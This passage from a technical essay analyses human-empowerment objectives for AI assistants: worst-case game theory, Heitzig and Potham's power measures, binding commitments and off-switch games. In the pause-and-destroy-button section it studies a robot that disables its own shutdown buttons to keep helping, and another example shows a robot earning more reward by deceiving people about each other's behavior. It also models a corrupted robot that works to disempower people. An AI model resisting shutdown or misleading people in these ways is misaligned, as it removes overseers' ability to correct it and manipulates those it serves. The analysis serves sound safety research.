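The person can guarantee a one-half chance by tossing their coin, since a fair toss matches half the time whatever the AI does. The AI can hold them to one half in the same way. If neither side could randomize, the max-min would be 0 and the min-max would be 1, but randomization brings both to one half. All three answers in the table are worst cases over the AI's choices, so a designer who reports a worst-case chance also has to specify what each side sees.

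How far an AI can reduce a person's power also depends on whether it knows the person's goal. Suppose the person may want either a match or a mismatch, and a designer computes individual power from these two goals with $\zeta = 2$. If the AI has to use the same policy for both goals, it can reduce individual power to −1 bit by choosing at random. It can't go lower even if it sees the person's coin first, because any policy that makes one goal harder makes the other easier. If it sees the coin and also knows the goal, it can always prevent success, so both capabilities are zero and individual power is minus infinity.

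Lloyd Shapley extended zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, to many steps in 1953. In his stochastic games, both players choose actions at the same time, and their choices determine the probabilities of the next state. For a person with goal $g$, the worst-case counterpart of goal-attainment capability is the value $V_g(s)$. It equals 1 once the goal is reached, 0 if the game ends elsewhere, and otherwise satisfies

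$$V_g(s) = \gamma_h \max_{p} \min_{a_r} \sum_{a_h} p(a_h) \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_h, a_r)\, V_g(s')$$

One can compute the values by starting with a guess for every state and applying the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge. If the players repeat matching pennies until the coins match, with a discount factor of 0.9, the successive values are 0.45, 0.65 and 0.74, and they approach 0.82. Without discounting, the value is 1, because a person who tosses a coin to choose each round will almost certainly get a match eventually.

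Game theorists also ask which outcomes a player can guarantee. A person is α-effective for a set of outcomes if one of their strategies leads into the set whatever the AI does. They are β-effective if, for each strategy of the AI, they have a reply that leads into the set. In matching pennies, the person is β-effective for a match but not α-effective, because the side they need to show depends on the AI's choice. The two definitions differ in the order of the maximum and minimum, since the person chooses before knowing the AI's strategy in α-effectivity and after knowing it in β-effectivity.

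Suppose the assistant in the door service has secretly decided to refuse either C or D, but not both, and the person wants to enter either room. For each possible decision, one of the two requests works, so the person is β-effective. But neither request is guaranteed to work, so the person isn't α-effective with a single move. With two moves they are, because they can ask for C and, if the door stays shut, ask for D. The worst-case score of 1.585 bits for this assistant corresponds to a person who already knows which door it will refuse.

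Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman built α-effectivity into a language for checking computer systems. Their alternating-time temporal logic, which they set out in a 2002 paper, includes statements such as

$$\langle\langle h \rangle\rangle \Diamond g$$

which means that the person $h$ has a strategy that eventually brings about $g$, whatever the other agents do. A program can check this by working backwards. It begins with the states where $g$ holds. It then adds every state in which the person has an action that leads into the collection for all possible AI actions, and repeats this until nothing more qualifies. In the door game with an assistant that may refuse, the base-2 logarithm of the number of rooms a person can secure in this sense is the worst-case score.

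A yes-or-no guarantee can be much more pessimistic than a probability. In repeated matching pennies, the formula for "the person eventually gets a match" is false, because for any fixed plan there is a sequence of AI moves that never matches it. But a person who chooses each move by tossing a coin has a 99.9 percent chance of a match within ten rounds, as long as the AI can't see the toss. Similarly, if a door jams once in a thousand tries, the room behind it counts as one the person can't secure in one move. Shapley's value therefore seems the more useful worst-case measure for an assistant meant to help people in a noisy world.

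### Robust planning and the cost of rectangularity

A robust Markov decision process treats uncertainty about the world as an imaginary opponent with limited choices. Garud Iyengar, and independently Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, developed methods for solving such problems in papers published in 2005. The planner specifies a set of possible transition probabilities $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ for each action in each state and then solves

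$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s') \Big]$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. To apply this to a person's power, the reward is success at a goal, the person is the planner and the possible AI behaviors produce the sets.

The equation assumes rectangularity, which removed the limit of one refused door in the door game. The opponent chooses independently for each state and action, so one can find each worst case separately. In the strict form used in the equation, the opponent also chooses after the person has settled on an action. For matching pennies, this treats the AI as though it could see the person's coin, and the value is 0. A weaker form requires independence only between states. The AI's choice within a state must then be the same whichever action the person takes, and the value is one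 half.

Rectangularity can make the worst case far worse than anything the AI could do. Suppose a person has to pass ten gates in a row, with one attempt at each, and the AI can tamper with a single gate so that it opens only half the time. The person's real worst-case chance of getting through is 50 percent. A rectangular calculation cannot limit the AI to one gate across different states, so it allows the AI to tamper with all ten, and the chance drops to about 0.1 percent. An assistant that relied on this figure would choose a detour that works 1 percent of the time over the gates.

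A designer could repair this example by recording in the state whether the AI has already tampered with a gate. The AI's options would then depend on the state, and the equation would give the right answer. But each limit recorded this way enlarges the state space, and a limit on the AI's general character, such as "it has the same attitude to every request", may be hard to record. Without rectangularity, finding the best robust plan is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

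The 2005 papers also compare an opponent that fixes its choices once with one that chooses again on every visit to a state. With rectangular sets, discounting and an unlimited horizon, the second opponent can do no more damage than the first to a planner whose rule depends only on the current state. This planner doesn't try to learn what the opponent has chosen, so it gains nothing when the choice stays fixed. For the lamp with three buttons, by contrast, whether the AI could change the wiring made a large difference.

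### What the worst case costs to compute

A conditional score takes one AI policy and produces one channel, or one ordinary planning problem for each goal. If the policy set is a list, the worst-case score can be found by repeating this calculation for each policy, but this is practical only when the list is short. An AI with four actions in each of 20 states has about a trillion policies that never randomize, and checking all of them could still miss the minimum because the most damaging policy may be random, as the coin toss was for the lamp with the switch.

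For a single step, convexity makes the search manageable, because moving downhill from any starting point leads to the lowest value. Postek and Ben-Tal (2017) turn the max-min capacity of a channel with uncertain transition probabilities into a standard convex optimization problem. General-purpose solvers can in principle handle small cases but are impractical for large ones, so they propose a simpler iterative method, which needs about ten times as many iterations for ten times the accuracy. Over several steps, the outcome probabilities contain products of the AI's choices at different times, and for policies without memory the problem is no longer convex in general.

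The worst case is easier to compute if the AI opponent can use a different policy for each goal. As with rectangularity, giving the opponent more power makes the calculation faster. For each goal, Shapley's equation replaces the maximum used in ordinary planning with a small game in every state, which a linear program can solve. The backward search in alternating-time temporal logic is faster still, since its running time grows only in proportion to the number of transitions in the model. But adding up values computed separately for each goal assumes that the AI knows what the person wants. Taking the minimum over a single AI policy for all goals avoids this assumption, but the goals can then no longer be solved one by one.

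One computational advantage of the worst-case score is that a designer who has a model of the world can compute it once and keep using it while the AI's policy changes during learning. But the worst-case score is harder to estimate from experience than a conditional score, which the contrastive method for effective empowerment estimates this way, because the worst policy in the set may never appear in the data. A designer could train a second AI to look for that policy, but if the second AI failed to find it, the score would be too high.

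No published work appears to have an assistant maximize the minimum of a person's empowerment over all the policies the assistant could follow. Guckelsberger and colleagues built an enemy character that lowers a player's empowerment, but it is an opponent and plans only a few steps ahead. Shah and colleagues argue that the single-agent definition of empowerment doesn't extend directly to several interacting agents, and they use an equilibrium among agents rather than a minimum over one agent's policies. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 measure is the closest to a worst-case objective for an assistant, but it counts goals instead of outcomes and takes the minimum over the robot's actions one step at a time.

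## A measure that plans for the worst and scores the actual policy

Heitzig and Potham use the minimum in that measure to predict what a person will do. They model a cautious person who plans for the worst case, expecting the robot to take the worst action that its commitments still allow. They then score this person's power conditionally, under the policy the robot actually follows.

### A cautious person beside the actual robot

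With one person and one robot, the calculation begins with what each action seems worth to a person who has goal $g$:

$$Q^m(s,g,a_h) = \min_{a_r \in \mathcal{A}_r(s)} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\,U(s',g) + \gamma_h V^m(s',g)\,\big]$$

$U(s',g)$ is 1 if the next state attains the goal and 0 otherwise. $V^m$ is the value the person expects from later steps, and $\mathcal{A}_r(s)$ is the set of actions the robot has not ruled out by a commitment. A state includes the history of commitments, so making a commitment changes $\mathcal{A}_r$ in later states. The minimum comes after the person's action and is taken separately for each goal, so the imagined robot knows both the action and the goal. In matching pennies, this person would expect to lose with either heads or tails.

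The person then acts on these values, but imperfectly:

$$\pi_h(a_h \mid s,g) = \nu\,\pi^0(a_h \mid s,g) + (1-\nu)\,\frac{e^{\beta_h Q^m(s,g,a_h)}}{\sum_a e^{\beta_h Q^m(s,g,a)}}$$

With probability $\nu$ the person follows a habit $\pi^0$, such as a social norm. Otherwise they favor actions that seem better, and a larger $\beta_h$ makes this preference stronger. $V^m(s,g)$ is the average of $Q^m$ over these choices. A fully rational person has $\nu = 0$ and an infinite $\beta_h$, and picks at random among actions tied for best.

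The score puts this behavior beside the robot's actual policy $\pi_r$:

$$V^e(s,g) = \mathbb{E}_{a_h \sim \pi_h,\; a_r \sim \pi_r}\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\,U(s',g) + \gamma_h V^e(s',g)\,\big]$$

$V^e$ is the 2025 version of goal-attainment capability and replaces $C_h$ in the formula for individual power $W_h$. It is never below $V^m$ when there is only one person, because the actual robot cannot do more damage than the imagined one.

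The robot's reward in each state combines the power of everyone affected:

$$U_r(s) = -\Big(\sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h(s)}\Big)^{\eta}$$

With $\xi = 1$, the formula protects each person's last binary choice. If two people have one bit each, the sum is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. If one drops to zero bits, that person alone contributes 1, so no gain for the other can make up for the loss. An $\eta$ above 1 makes the robot prefer power that stays fairly even over time. The robot adds up these rewards, discounted by $\gamma_r$, and favors actions with higher totals, though it doesn't always take the best one.

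### Two unlabeled buttons

Heitzig and Potham explain the minimum with a small game. A robot can do task A or task B, and a person wants one of them done. The person has two buttons. The robot may do a task at once, commit to doing A after one button and B after the other, or pass. If it passes, it can still plan to respond to the buttons, but the person doesn't know the plan. We assume the person is fully rational, set $\zeta = 2$, apply no discounting, and ignore the option of pressing neither button.

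After a commitment, the person knows which button to press and can get either task with certainty, so the sum is $1 + 1 = 2$ and the power is 1 bit. If the robot does A, someone who wanted A is satisfied and someone who wanted B is not, so the sum is 1 and the power is 0 bits. If the robot passes, each button might lead to the wrong task, so both have a worst-case value of zero and the person picks one at random. Even if the robot then responds as it planned, each goal is achieved only half the time. The sum is $\tfrac14 + \tfrac14 = \tfrac12$, and the power is −1 bit.

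The table compares this measure with two alternatives. One is conditional throughout, so the modeled person knows the robot's plan. The other is worst-case throughout, so the score is also based on the worst policy that the robot's commitments allow.

| What the robot does | 2025 measure (bits) | Conditional throughout | Worst-case throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to a meaning for each button | 1 | 1 | 1 |
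| Does one task at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes and plans to respond to the buttons | −1 | 1 | −1 or −∞ |
| Passes and plans to do A in any case | 0 | 0 | −1 or −∞ |

In the last column, the value is −1 if the worst policy has to be the same for both goals, and minus infinity if the imagined robot knows which task the person wants. A plan doesn't change either value because it doesn't remove any policy from the set. A score that is conditional throughout gives the robot no reason to commit, since a good plan already gets the full bit. The 2025 measure and the fully worst-case score are both higher when the robot commits.

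The advantage disappears if people make too many mistakes. A person who presses the wrong button with probability $\epsilon$ has $1 + 2\log_2(1-\epsilon)$ bits after a commitment. This falls below zero when $\epsilon$ exceeds about 29 percent, and the robot would then pick a task itself instead of letting the person choose.

These comparisons use the person's power right after the robot's first move. The robot's full objective sums negative rewards over time, so the total is less negative when the game ends sooner. With $\eta = 1.1$ and $\gamma_r = 0.99$, doing a task at once would score −1 if the game stopped there. Committing would score about −2.44 because the person passes through two more states before the task is done, so the robot would not commit. The example works as intended if the finished state keeps counting at every later step, which is how Heitzig and Potham treat permanent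 outcomes such as a coma in other examples.

### What the minimum is for

Heitzig and Potham use the minimum partly because it rewards commitments, though they do not defend it as realistic psychology. A commitment shrinks $\mathcal{A}_r$ in later states, which can raise the worst-case value of the person's actions but never lower it. The person can then tell useful actions from useless ones, and the robot doesn't have to guess what they want. By committing to fixed meanings for buttons or spoken commands, a robot could become an assistant that follows instructions.

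Their other reason is computational. The modeled person reacts to what the robot has ruled out, not what it plans, so the robot can work out the person's behavior before choosing its own policy. If each side's behavior depended on a prediction of the other's, there might be several equilibria, and each side would have to keep adjusting to the other during learning.

In the button game, the person's ignorance of the robot's plan is enough to produce the score of −1 bit, even without pessimism. Heitzig and Potham note that if the minimum were replaced by an average over the robot's possible actions, both buttons would seem worth one half, so the person would still choose at random and the score would stay the same.

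Pessimism does matter when the person has an alternative. Suppose someone can get in by climbing through a window, which works 40 percent of the time, or by asking a robot to open a door. The robot would open it but has not committed to doing so. If the person plans for the worse of the robot's two possible responses, opening or refusing, asking seems worthless, so they try the window. If they plan for the average of the two, asking seems to have a 50 percent chance of working, so they ask and always get in. A robot whose measure uses the worst case can therefore raise the person's chance from 40 to 100 percent by committing to open the door, while a robot whose measure uses the average gains nothing by committing.

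In the door game from earlier, the design that the measure favors depends on whether the assistant can commit to opening both doors. Without a commitment, someone who wants C considers all four moves equally hopeless, so they ask for C only one time in four, and the same holds for D. Staying in A and walking to B remain certain. The door service is therefore worth $\log_2(2 + 2\cdot\tfrac1{16}) = 1.09$ bits, less than the key's 1.585 bits, even though the assistant would grant every request. With the commitment, the door service is worth 2 bits, more than the key.

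A robot often has more possible policies than buttons to label. If the person is rational and only their immediate power counts, the best labels give every goal at least one button that serves it well. Heitzig and Potham suggest finding these labels by a form of clustering. The robot divides the goals into as many groups as there are buttons and computes a good policy for each group. It then moves each goal to the group whose policy serves it best, and repeats the process until the groups stop changing.

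The robot can also gain from deceiving people when their expectations differ from what really happens. In another of their examples, two people each decide whether to cooperate, and each has a single goal. A person who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating, with a one-third chance of success instead of one sixth. If the robot makes both expect defection, both cooperate and each succeeds three quarters of the time. With correct beliefs, they settle into an outcome where one person always succeeds and the other succeeds one third of the time. The robot's reward is higher when the sum inside it is smaller. That sum is about 3.6 under the false beliefs and 10 under the correct ones, so the robot earns more reward by misleading them. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalizing the difference between people's beliefs about one another and their likely behavior.

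### Solving for a policy that appears in its own score

In a game that never returns to an earlier state, the robot can solve for its policy and its reward together by backward induction. The calculation starts at the end and moves toward the beginning. At each state, the values of all later states are already known. The robot uses them to compute the person's behavior and the total reward that would follow each of its own actions. Those totals give its action probabilities:

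$$\pi_r(a_r \mid s) \propto \big(-Q_r(s,a_r)\big)^{-\beta_r}$$

$Q_r$ is always negative, so an action with half the expected loss of another is $2^{\beta_r}$ times as likely, or 32 times as likely for $\beta_r = 5$. Once these probabilities are fixed, the robot can compute the person's power in the current state and then move back one step.

In this procedure, $Q_r$ contains rewards only from the next state onward, so the robot doesn't consider how its present choice affects the person's power in the present state or in the past. If the person has pressed a button and no commitment exists, doing A and doing B both lead to a finished game with zero bits, so the robot is indifferent and picks one at random. It has no reason to carry out a plan to respond to the button, even if that plan was the best one beforehand. A commitment therefore informs the person and holds the robot to a response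 that its objective would not otherwise favor.

When a game can return to earlier states, there is no final step to start from, so one has to find values that are consistent with each other. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees at least one solution for the person's side of the equations, but there may be several. Heitzig and Potham give an example with a passive robot, in which a person can stay in a good state and earn a reward of 1 at every step, or leave it forever and earn nothing. The longer the person expects to stay before leaving by mistake, the more staying seems worth, and the more care they take to stay.

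With $\gamma_h = 0.99$ and $\beta_h = 0.25$, the equations have solutions in which the person stays at each step with probability about 0.69, 0.89 or almost 1. (The different figures in the paper for this example do not satisfy its equations.) Computing the person's behavior before the robot's policy therefore removes one source of multiple solutions but leaves this one.

Heitzig and Potham conjecture that one could single out a solution by starting with completely random behavior and gradually increasing $\beta_h$ and $\beta_r$. They doubt that this always works because of their own example, where the solution that starts at one half when $\beta_h = 0$ disappears near $\beta_h = 0.29$, leaving only a solution close to 1. A tiny change in a robot's estimate of a person's reliability could therefore abruptly change its estimate of that person's power.

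For larger problems, they propose learning in two phases. In the first, a simulated person practices reaching each goal beside a robot that increasingly often picks whatever action hurts that goal most. This produces a fixed model of the person. In the second, the robot learns its own policy together with the capabilities $V^e$ that this policy produces. Goals change at intervals, so the robot cannot specialize in one. They expect the first phase to converge reliably but are less sure about the second, because the robot's reward shifts as its policy changes. They use soft action probabilities partly to keep small errors from causing large jumps.

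### A key, a door and five training runs

Heitzig and Potham tested the two-phase method in a gridworld with one robot and one simulated person. A locked door separated the person from a green square they wanted to reach. The person couldn't open the door. The robot didn't know about the square and treated every open cell as a possible goal.

The experiment used $\zeta = 2$, $\xi = 1$ and $\eta = 1.1$, with both discount factors at 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.1. The robot's $\beta_r$ rose to 5 during training, so the robot explored at first and became more consistent later. Both learners received exploration bonuses that faded over time, and the simulated person received extra reward for moving closer to a goal. The five successful runs, in which the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and stepped aside, each used a different random seed.

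The robot learned this sequence from an objective that doesn't refer to keys or doors, which is a useful check that the equations can be learned together. The sequence required some planning, because picking up the key does nothing for the person until the door is open. But all five runs used the same map, and the paper reports no comparison with other objectives. A robot that maximized ordinary empowerment, or one whose human model used an average instead of the minimum, might also have opened the door.

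The experiment also provides little evidence about commitments, because the robot cannot make one in the grid as described. Training included the cautious human model, but nobody tested the model's main purpose. As with the earlier assistants, nobody replaced the trained robot with a less helpful one to see how much of the person's power remained. Heitzig and Potham describe the experiment as a proof of concept and call for tests with real people in large, safety-critical settings.

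### What changed in 2026

The 2026 version of the measure drops the minimum. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues restate it, the robot's policy stays fixed and the person follows a given model of behavior for each goal. The model might describe a cautious person, a careless one or someone who knows the robot well, and any pessimism about the robot has to come from that model.

The definition of success also changed. In 2025, a person could collect the reward for a goal repeatedly if one of the goal's states could be reached from another, so Heitzig and Potham had to rule out such goals. The 2026 recursion stops as soon as the person attains the goal. It follows from six axioms, which determine capability up to a change of scale. Among other things, the axioms require that capability be lowest for an unreachable goal and highest for one already attained, and that it rise when the prospects for the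 next state improve.

Further axioms lead to the formula for individual power. If the ranking of two situations never depends on goals that are equally attainable in both, the measure must add up some function $f$ of the capabilities. The ranking must also stay the same when a delay multiplies all capabilities by the same factor, which leaves only powers and logarithms for $f$. Some goals may be unreachable and so have zero capability, where logarithms and negative powers are undefined. This leaves $f(C) = C^{\zeta}$ with $\zeta > 0$, and the preference for reliability requires $\zeta > 1$.

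The outer logarithm comes from a requirement that power add up when someone plays two independent games at once. The chance of attaining a goal in each game is the product of the separate chances, and the sum splits accordingly:

$$\sum_{g_1,g_2} \big(C(g_1)\,C(g_2)\big)^{\zeta} = \sum_{g_1} C(g_1)^{\zeta} \cdot \sum_{g_2} C(g_2)^{\zeta}$$

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum of bits. The axioms do not fix $\zeta$. The argument for $\zeta = 2$ is based on three situations with $k$ possible outcomes, each of them a goal. A person who can choose any outcome has $\log_2 k$ bits, and one who faces a single fixed outcome has zero. If the outcome is completely random, the formula gives $(1-\zeta)\log_2 k$. With $\zeta = 2$ this is $-\log_2 k$, the negative of the value when the person can choose any outcome. This symmetry is appealing, but someone who cares more about reliability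 could reasonably choose a larger exponent.

Small changes in these definitions can alter what the robot does. Suppose a person gives the wrong order one time in ten, and the robot can commit to acting only after a certain number of confirmations. Under the 2025 formula, a robot that considers only the person's immediate power would ask for two confirmations, which would raise the person's capability for each task from 0.90 to 0.99. The 2026 formula also discounts the time that a successful round of confirmations takes, so the same robot would ask for only one.

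The measure also depends on which goals are listed. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximizing capabilities could game the choice of its goal family. In the door game, suppose someone lists room C as two goals, one with the lamp lit and one with it dark, and the person can secure either. If both doors open on request, individual power rises from 2 bits to 2.32, although nothing in the building has changed.

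Commitments remain valuable in 2026, under a proposition similar to one from 2025. It assumes a robot that can commit at the start to any deterministic policy and that fully maximizes its objective. It also assumes a single, perfectly rational person who assigns nonzero probability to every action the robot has not ruled out, and whose goals do not depend on whether the robot commits. Under these assumptions, the robot does at least as well, and in most cases strictly better, by committing immediately to the policy it would have followed anyway.

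The proof compares the same game with and without the commitment. The robot behaves identically in both, so a person who knows its policy could always act as they would have without knowing it. So at every state, their capability for each goal is at least as high with the commitment. This part of the argument is sound, but the robot's objective also depends on which states the person visits, and knowing the policy can change that.

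Suppose a person wants one of two tasks done. They can hand it to the robot, which would do it perfectly, or do it themselves a step later with a 90 percent chance of success. If they fail, the other task gets done instead. Without a commitment from the robot, they do the task themselves and have 0.70 bits of power both now and at the next step. With a commitment, they hand it over. They then have 1 bit of power before they give the order and 0 bits afterwards, because they can no longer change their mind. With the 2025 reward and almost no discounting, the losses total 1.18 without the commitment and 1.47 with it. A robot that counts later power would prefer not to commit, so the proposition needs a further condition, such as that the robot counts only immediate power.

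### When a commitment can be broken

If a robot commits itself completely, it has only one permitted action in each later state. The worst case over its remaining policies then equals the conditional score, and the person's power is as robust as the commitment. Rewarding commitments can therefore make the two computations give the same result, provided the robot's model of the world is right about what the robot can no longer do.

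The measure rewards a commitment only if it changes what people do. If a robot already heats a house without being asked, a commitment to continue would not affect the residents' behavior, so it would not change their scored power. The measure would therefore give the robot no reason to give up its ability to turn the heating off. The measure also doesn't distinguish a person who holds keys to doors C and D from one who holds a binding promise that both doors will open on request.

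Now suppose that the commitment in the button game is less reliable than it seems. The person trusts it, but the robot does the wrong task with probability $q$. Individual power is then

$$W_h = 1 + 2\log_2(1-q)$$

At $q = 0.1$ this is 0.70 bits, and at $q = 0.5$ it is −1 bit, the same as with no commitment. When $q$ is above one half, the person would be better off ignoring the promise and pressing a button at random. If the robot breaks its promise nine times in ten, the value is −5.64 bits.

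The 2025 measure treats a possible breach differently depending on where the designer puts it in the model. If breaking the promise is an action the robot could still choose, it stays in $\mathcal{A}_r$. The minimum then gives both buttons a value of zero, so the commitment is worthless however unlikely the breach is. If the breach is an accident that happens with probability 0.1, it belongs in the transition probabilities. The person then relies on the promise and has 0.70 bits. A software update that changes the robot's behavior could plausibly go in either place.

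Ordinary commitments often work by attaching a penalty to breaking them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) counts an actor as committed when going back would be impossible or would leave the actor significantly worse off. The 2025 measure doesn't count the second kind of commitment, because the imagined worst-case robot can still take an action that carries a penalty. The 2026 version's model of human behavior lets a designer relax this by giving the person some trust in penalties. The person's power would then depend on whether the penalty actually deters the robot.

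The promises today's AI agents make are far from binding. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines whether an agent has the means to do what it promises, such as the ability to act after the conversation ends, schedule an action or remember the promise in a later session. It defines a promise as feasible if at least one possible course of action would fulfill it in time. A binding commitment is much stronger, because every course of action still open to the agent must fulfill it.

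Agents may also drop promises that they could keep. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) placed language models in scripted workplace chats and found that larger models, and those that reasoned before answering, abandoned promises on anyone's direct word. Smaller models kept promises even after the person they had promised released them from the promise. A robot that modeled such promises as removing actions from $\mathcal{A}_r$ would overestimate the power of everyone who relied on them.

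Technical devices can bind an agent more tightly, but each covers only some failures. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of a blockchain contract that transfers money under stated conditions and that the other party can check. It also notes that a commitment built into an agent's weights fails if the user shuts the agent down. For the door service, a comparable device would be a lock that opens on request without involving the assistant. It would protect the person if the assistant's policy changed, but not if the power failed.

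Heitzig and Potham say their protection against disempowerment is guaranteed only relative to the robot's world model and their definition of power, and they recommend soft maximization because either could be wrong. Full commitment at the start fits poorly with that caution, because if the robot has misjudged what a command will do, a binding promise to obey it prevents the robot from correcting the mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes this danger as losing recourse in high-stakes situations. A designer could allow correction by having the robot commit to one task at a time, or by making an exception for a human order to stop, though Heitzig and Potham's objective can lead a robot to disable a button that would destroy it.

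## Pause buttons, destroy buttons and corrupted robots

Both of Heitzig and Potham's papers use a small game to work out which off switches a robot would leave working. The robot has one button that pauses it and another that destroys it. While it is running, it can disable both buttons, enable only the pause button, or enable both. The person has many goals unrelated to the buttons and can attain $y$ of them with the robot's help, but only $x$ without it.

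| State | Goals within the person's reach |
|---|---|
| Running, both buttons disabled | $y$ |
| Running, pause button enabled | $y + 1$ |
| Running, both buttons enabled | $y + 2$ |
| Paused, pause button enabled | $x + 1$ |
| Paused, both buttons enabled | $x + 2$ |
| Destroyed | $x$ |

These figures are effective numbers of goals. The 2026 proof labels them as bits but uses them as numbers of goals in its calculations. An effective number of 100 goals corresponds to 6.64 bits of individual power. Each working button adds one goal because the person might want to use it.

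The robot expects the person to keep it paused with probability $p$ at each step and, if the destroy button works, to press that button with probability $q$. In the examples below, the robot's loss at each step is 1 divided by the number of goals within reach, and each step counts 0.99 times as much as the one before. The robot chooses the settings with the smallest total loss.

### Which buttons the robot enables

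Suppose the person can attain 100 goals with the robot's help and 90 without it. If the robot disables both buttons, its loss is 1/100 at every step. If it enables the pause button, its loss is 1/101 while running and 1/91 while paused. With $\gamma$ for the discount factor, enabling the pause button is better if

$$\gamma p < \frac{x+1}{y\,(y-x)}$$

The right-hand side is 0.091 here. In their 2026 simulation with these values, Heitzig and Potham likewise found that the robot enables the pause button when $p$ is below about 1/11. If the robot expected the person to keep it paused a fifth of the time, it would disable the button. The limit on $p$ is lower for a more helpful robot. It would drop to about 1 percent if the person had only 50 goals without the robot.

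The destroy button also adds one goal, but a person who uses it permanently loses the robot's help. With $p = 0.01$, the same equations imply that the robot enables this button only if $q$ is below about 0.0008 per step.

In the 2025 paper, Heitzig and Potham keep $y = 100$ and $p = 0.01$ and examine how the choice depends on $x$. With $q = 0.01$, the robot would enable the destroy button only if $x$ were above 100, which is impossible because $x$ is assumed to be smaller than $y$. With $q = 0.001$, the threshold is about 92, so a robot that contributes fewer than about eight of the person's 100 goals would enable the button.

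They also calculated that the robot would disable both buttons only if $x$ were below about 1. That figure is too low because their formula omits the possibility that the person destroys the robot while it is running. Correcting this raises the threshold to about 49, which agrees with the 2026 equations.

| Goals without the robot ($y = 100$, $p = 0.01$) | Robot's choice if $q = 0.01$ | Robot's choice if $q = 0.001$ |
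|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 49 | Disables both | Disables both |
| 49 to 92 | Enables pause only | Enables pause only |
| 92 to 100 | Enables pause only | Enables both |

The thresholds also depend on how one counts the goals the buttons provide. If power in bits added up across independent games, as the 2026 axioms require, a working pause button would double the number of goals, because the person could combine each old goal with having the robot paused or running. With $y = 100$ and $x = 90$, the robot would then enable the pause button for any $p$. With $p = 0.01$, it would also enable the destroy button for any $q$ up to about 0.4 percent, five times the earlier limit.

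### Why destruction only costs power

In this game, a running robot never does harm, so destroying it cannot protect anyone. The robot always gives the person at least $y$ goals while it runs, and destroying it leaves them with only $x$, which is smaller. The destroy button's only benefit in the score is the extra goal, which the robot weighs against the permanent loss of its help. The conditional computation produces this result because the robot expects to stay helpful.

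In Heitzig and Potham's game, the person's judgment doesn't count either. Because $p$ and $q$ are the same however the robot behaves, the robot learns nothing from a press about whether it has gone wrong. By contrast, the robot in Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game is unsure whether its objective is right. It treats the person's decision to switch it off as evidence that continuing would be bad, so it has a reason to keep the switch working.

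*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a definition by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, under which an agent must shut down when someone presses the button and must not try to prevent or cause the press. Heitzig and Potham's robot obeys any working button, but when it disables a button, it breaks the rule against preventing a press. The 2026 paper limits such duties to specified circumstances, since the desirable shutdown behavior may depend on the situation. A designer could therefore require the robot to accept every pause but not every order to destroy itself. The designer would then have to require it to accept destruction when it has become dangerous, a case the button game leaves out.

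### A small chance of hostility

A calculation that is not in either paper adds the missing case. Suppose the robot is hostile with probability $d$, and a hostile robot leaves the person with only 10 goals while it is running. As before, the person has 100 goals with a helpful robot and 90 without a robot. The person recognizes and destroys a hostile robot, but also destroys a helpful one by mistake with probability 0.01. For simplicity, the calculation averages the numbers of goals and ignores the extra goals that the buttons provide.

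Without a destroy button, the person has $100(1-d) + 10d$ goals on average. With one, they have $99.9(1-d) + 90d$. The button saves 80 goals if the robot is hostile and costs 0.1 on average if it is helpful, so it is worth having when

$$80d > 0.1(1-d)$$

This is true once $d$ exceeds about 0.00125, or one in 800. If the robot used the papers' loss, 1 divided by the number of goals, which gives more weight to low power, the threshold would be about one in 8,000.

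The result depends heavily on whether the person can tell the two kinds of robot apart. If they press the button 1 percent of the time regardless of which kind they have, the threshold rises to 11 percent, because a random press helps only when a running robot is, on average, worse than no robot.

Repeated mistakes also raise the threshold. Suppose the person has a 1 percent chance of destroying a helpful robot at every step, as in the 2025 example, instead of once. With a discount factor of 0.99, the person then loses about half of the robot's help to accidents, and $d$ must exceed about 6 percent. A designer could reduce this loss by requiring two people to press the button, as long as this didn't also make it harder to stop a hostile robot.

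All these figures depend on the button working when the person needs it. In Heitzig and Potham's game, a running robot can disable the button whenever the person hasn't just pressed one. A hostile robot would disable it at the first opportunity, so the button protects the person reliably only if the robot can't disable it.

### Failure rates and a reversed objective

Heitzig and Potham suggest two ways to make the robot account for its own failure. One adds a probability, at each step, that the robot becomes defunct, temporarily or permanently, and does nothing. They set this probability above $1 - \gamma$, which is 1 percent per step for a discount factor of 0.99, so that failure is likely to come before discounting makes the future unimportant. This should discourage policies, such as the door service, that make people rely too much on the robot's presence.

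In the button game, the possibility that the robot becomes defunct reduces the loss from accidental destruction, because the robot's help would have ended at some point anyway. If the robot has a 2 percent chance of failing permanently at each step, an accident destroys about 34 steps' worth of help instead of 100. This hedge makes the robot less reluctant to allow its own destruction. But it gives the person no reason to destroy the robot, because a defunct robot leaves the person with $x$ goals, the same as a destroyed one.

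The other hedge guards against the robot turning hostile. The designer adds a flag to the state that records whether the robot has become corrupted, and a small rate at which it becomes permanently corrupted. In corrupted states, the calculation reverses the sign of human power, so the corrupted robot tries to make people as powerless as it can. When the uncorrupted robot evaluates a future in which it becomes corrupted, the calculation reverses the sign of that future's long-term score. This second reversal is meant to count the corrupted robot's success as a loss for humans.

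The long-term score is minus the logarithm of a discounted sum of losses, so it depends partly on how many steps remain. The second reversal unintentionally reverses that part too. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no end to the game, a future in which a helpful robot gives one person 100 goals has a total loss of 1. A future in which a corrupted robot leaves them 10 goals should have a total loss of 10, but the calculation gives 0.001, so corruption would appear far better than continued help.

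The error disappears only when the game is about to end. A designer could fix it by using the reversed objective to predict what a corrupted robot would do, then scoring the resulting states with the ordinary formula. Heitzig and Potham give no worked example of either hedge, so a robot's behavior under them remains untested.

The repaired corruption hedge falls between the conditional and worst-case computations. The table uses the simple averages from the hostility example and assumes a destroy button that the robot cannot disable.

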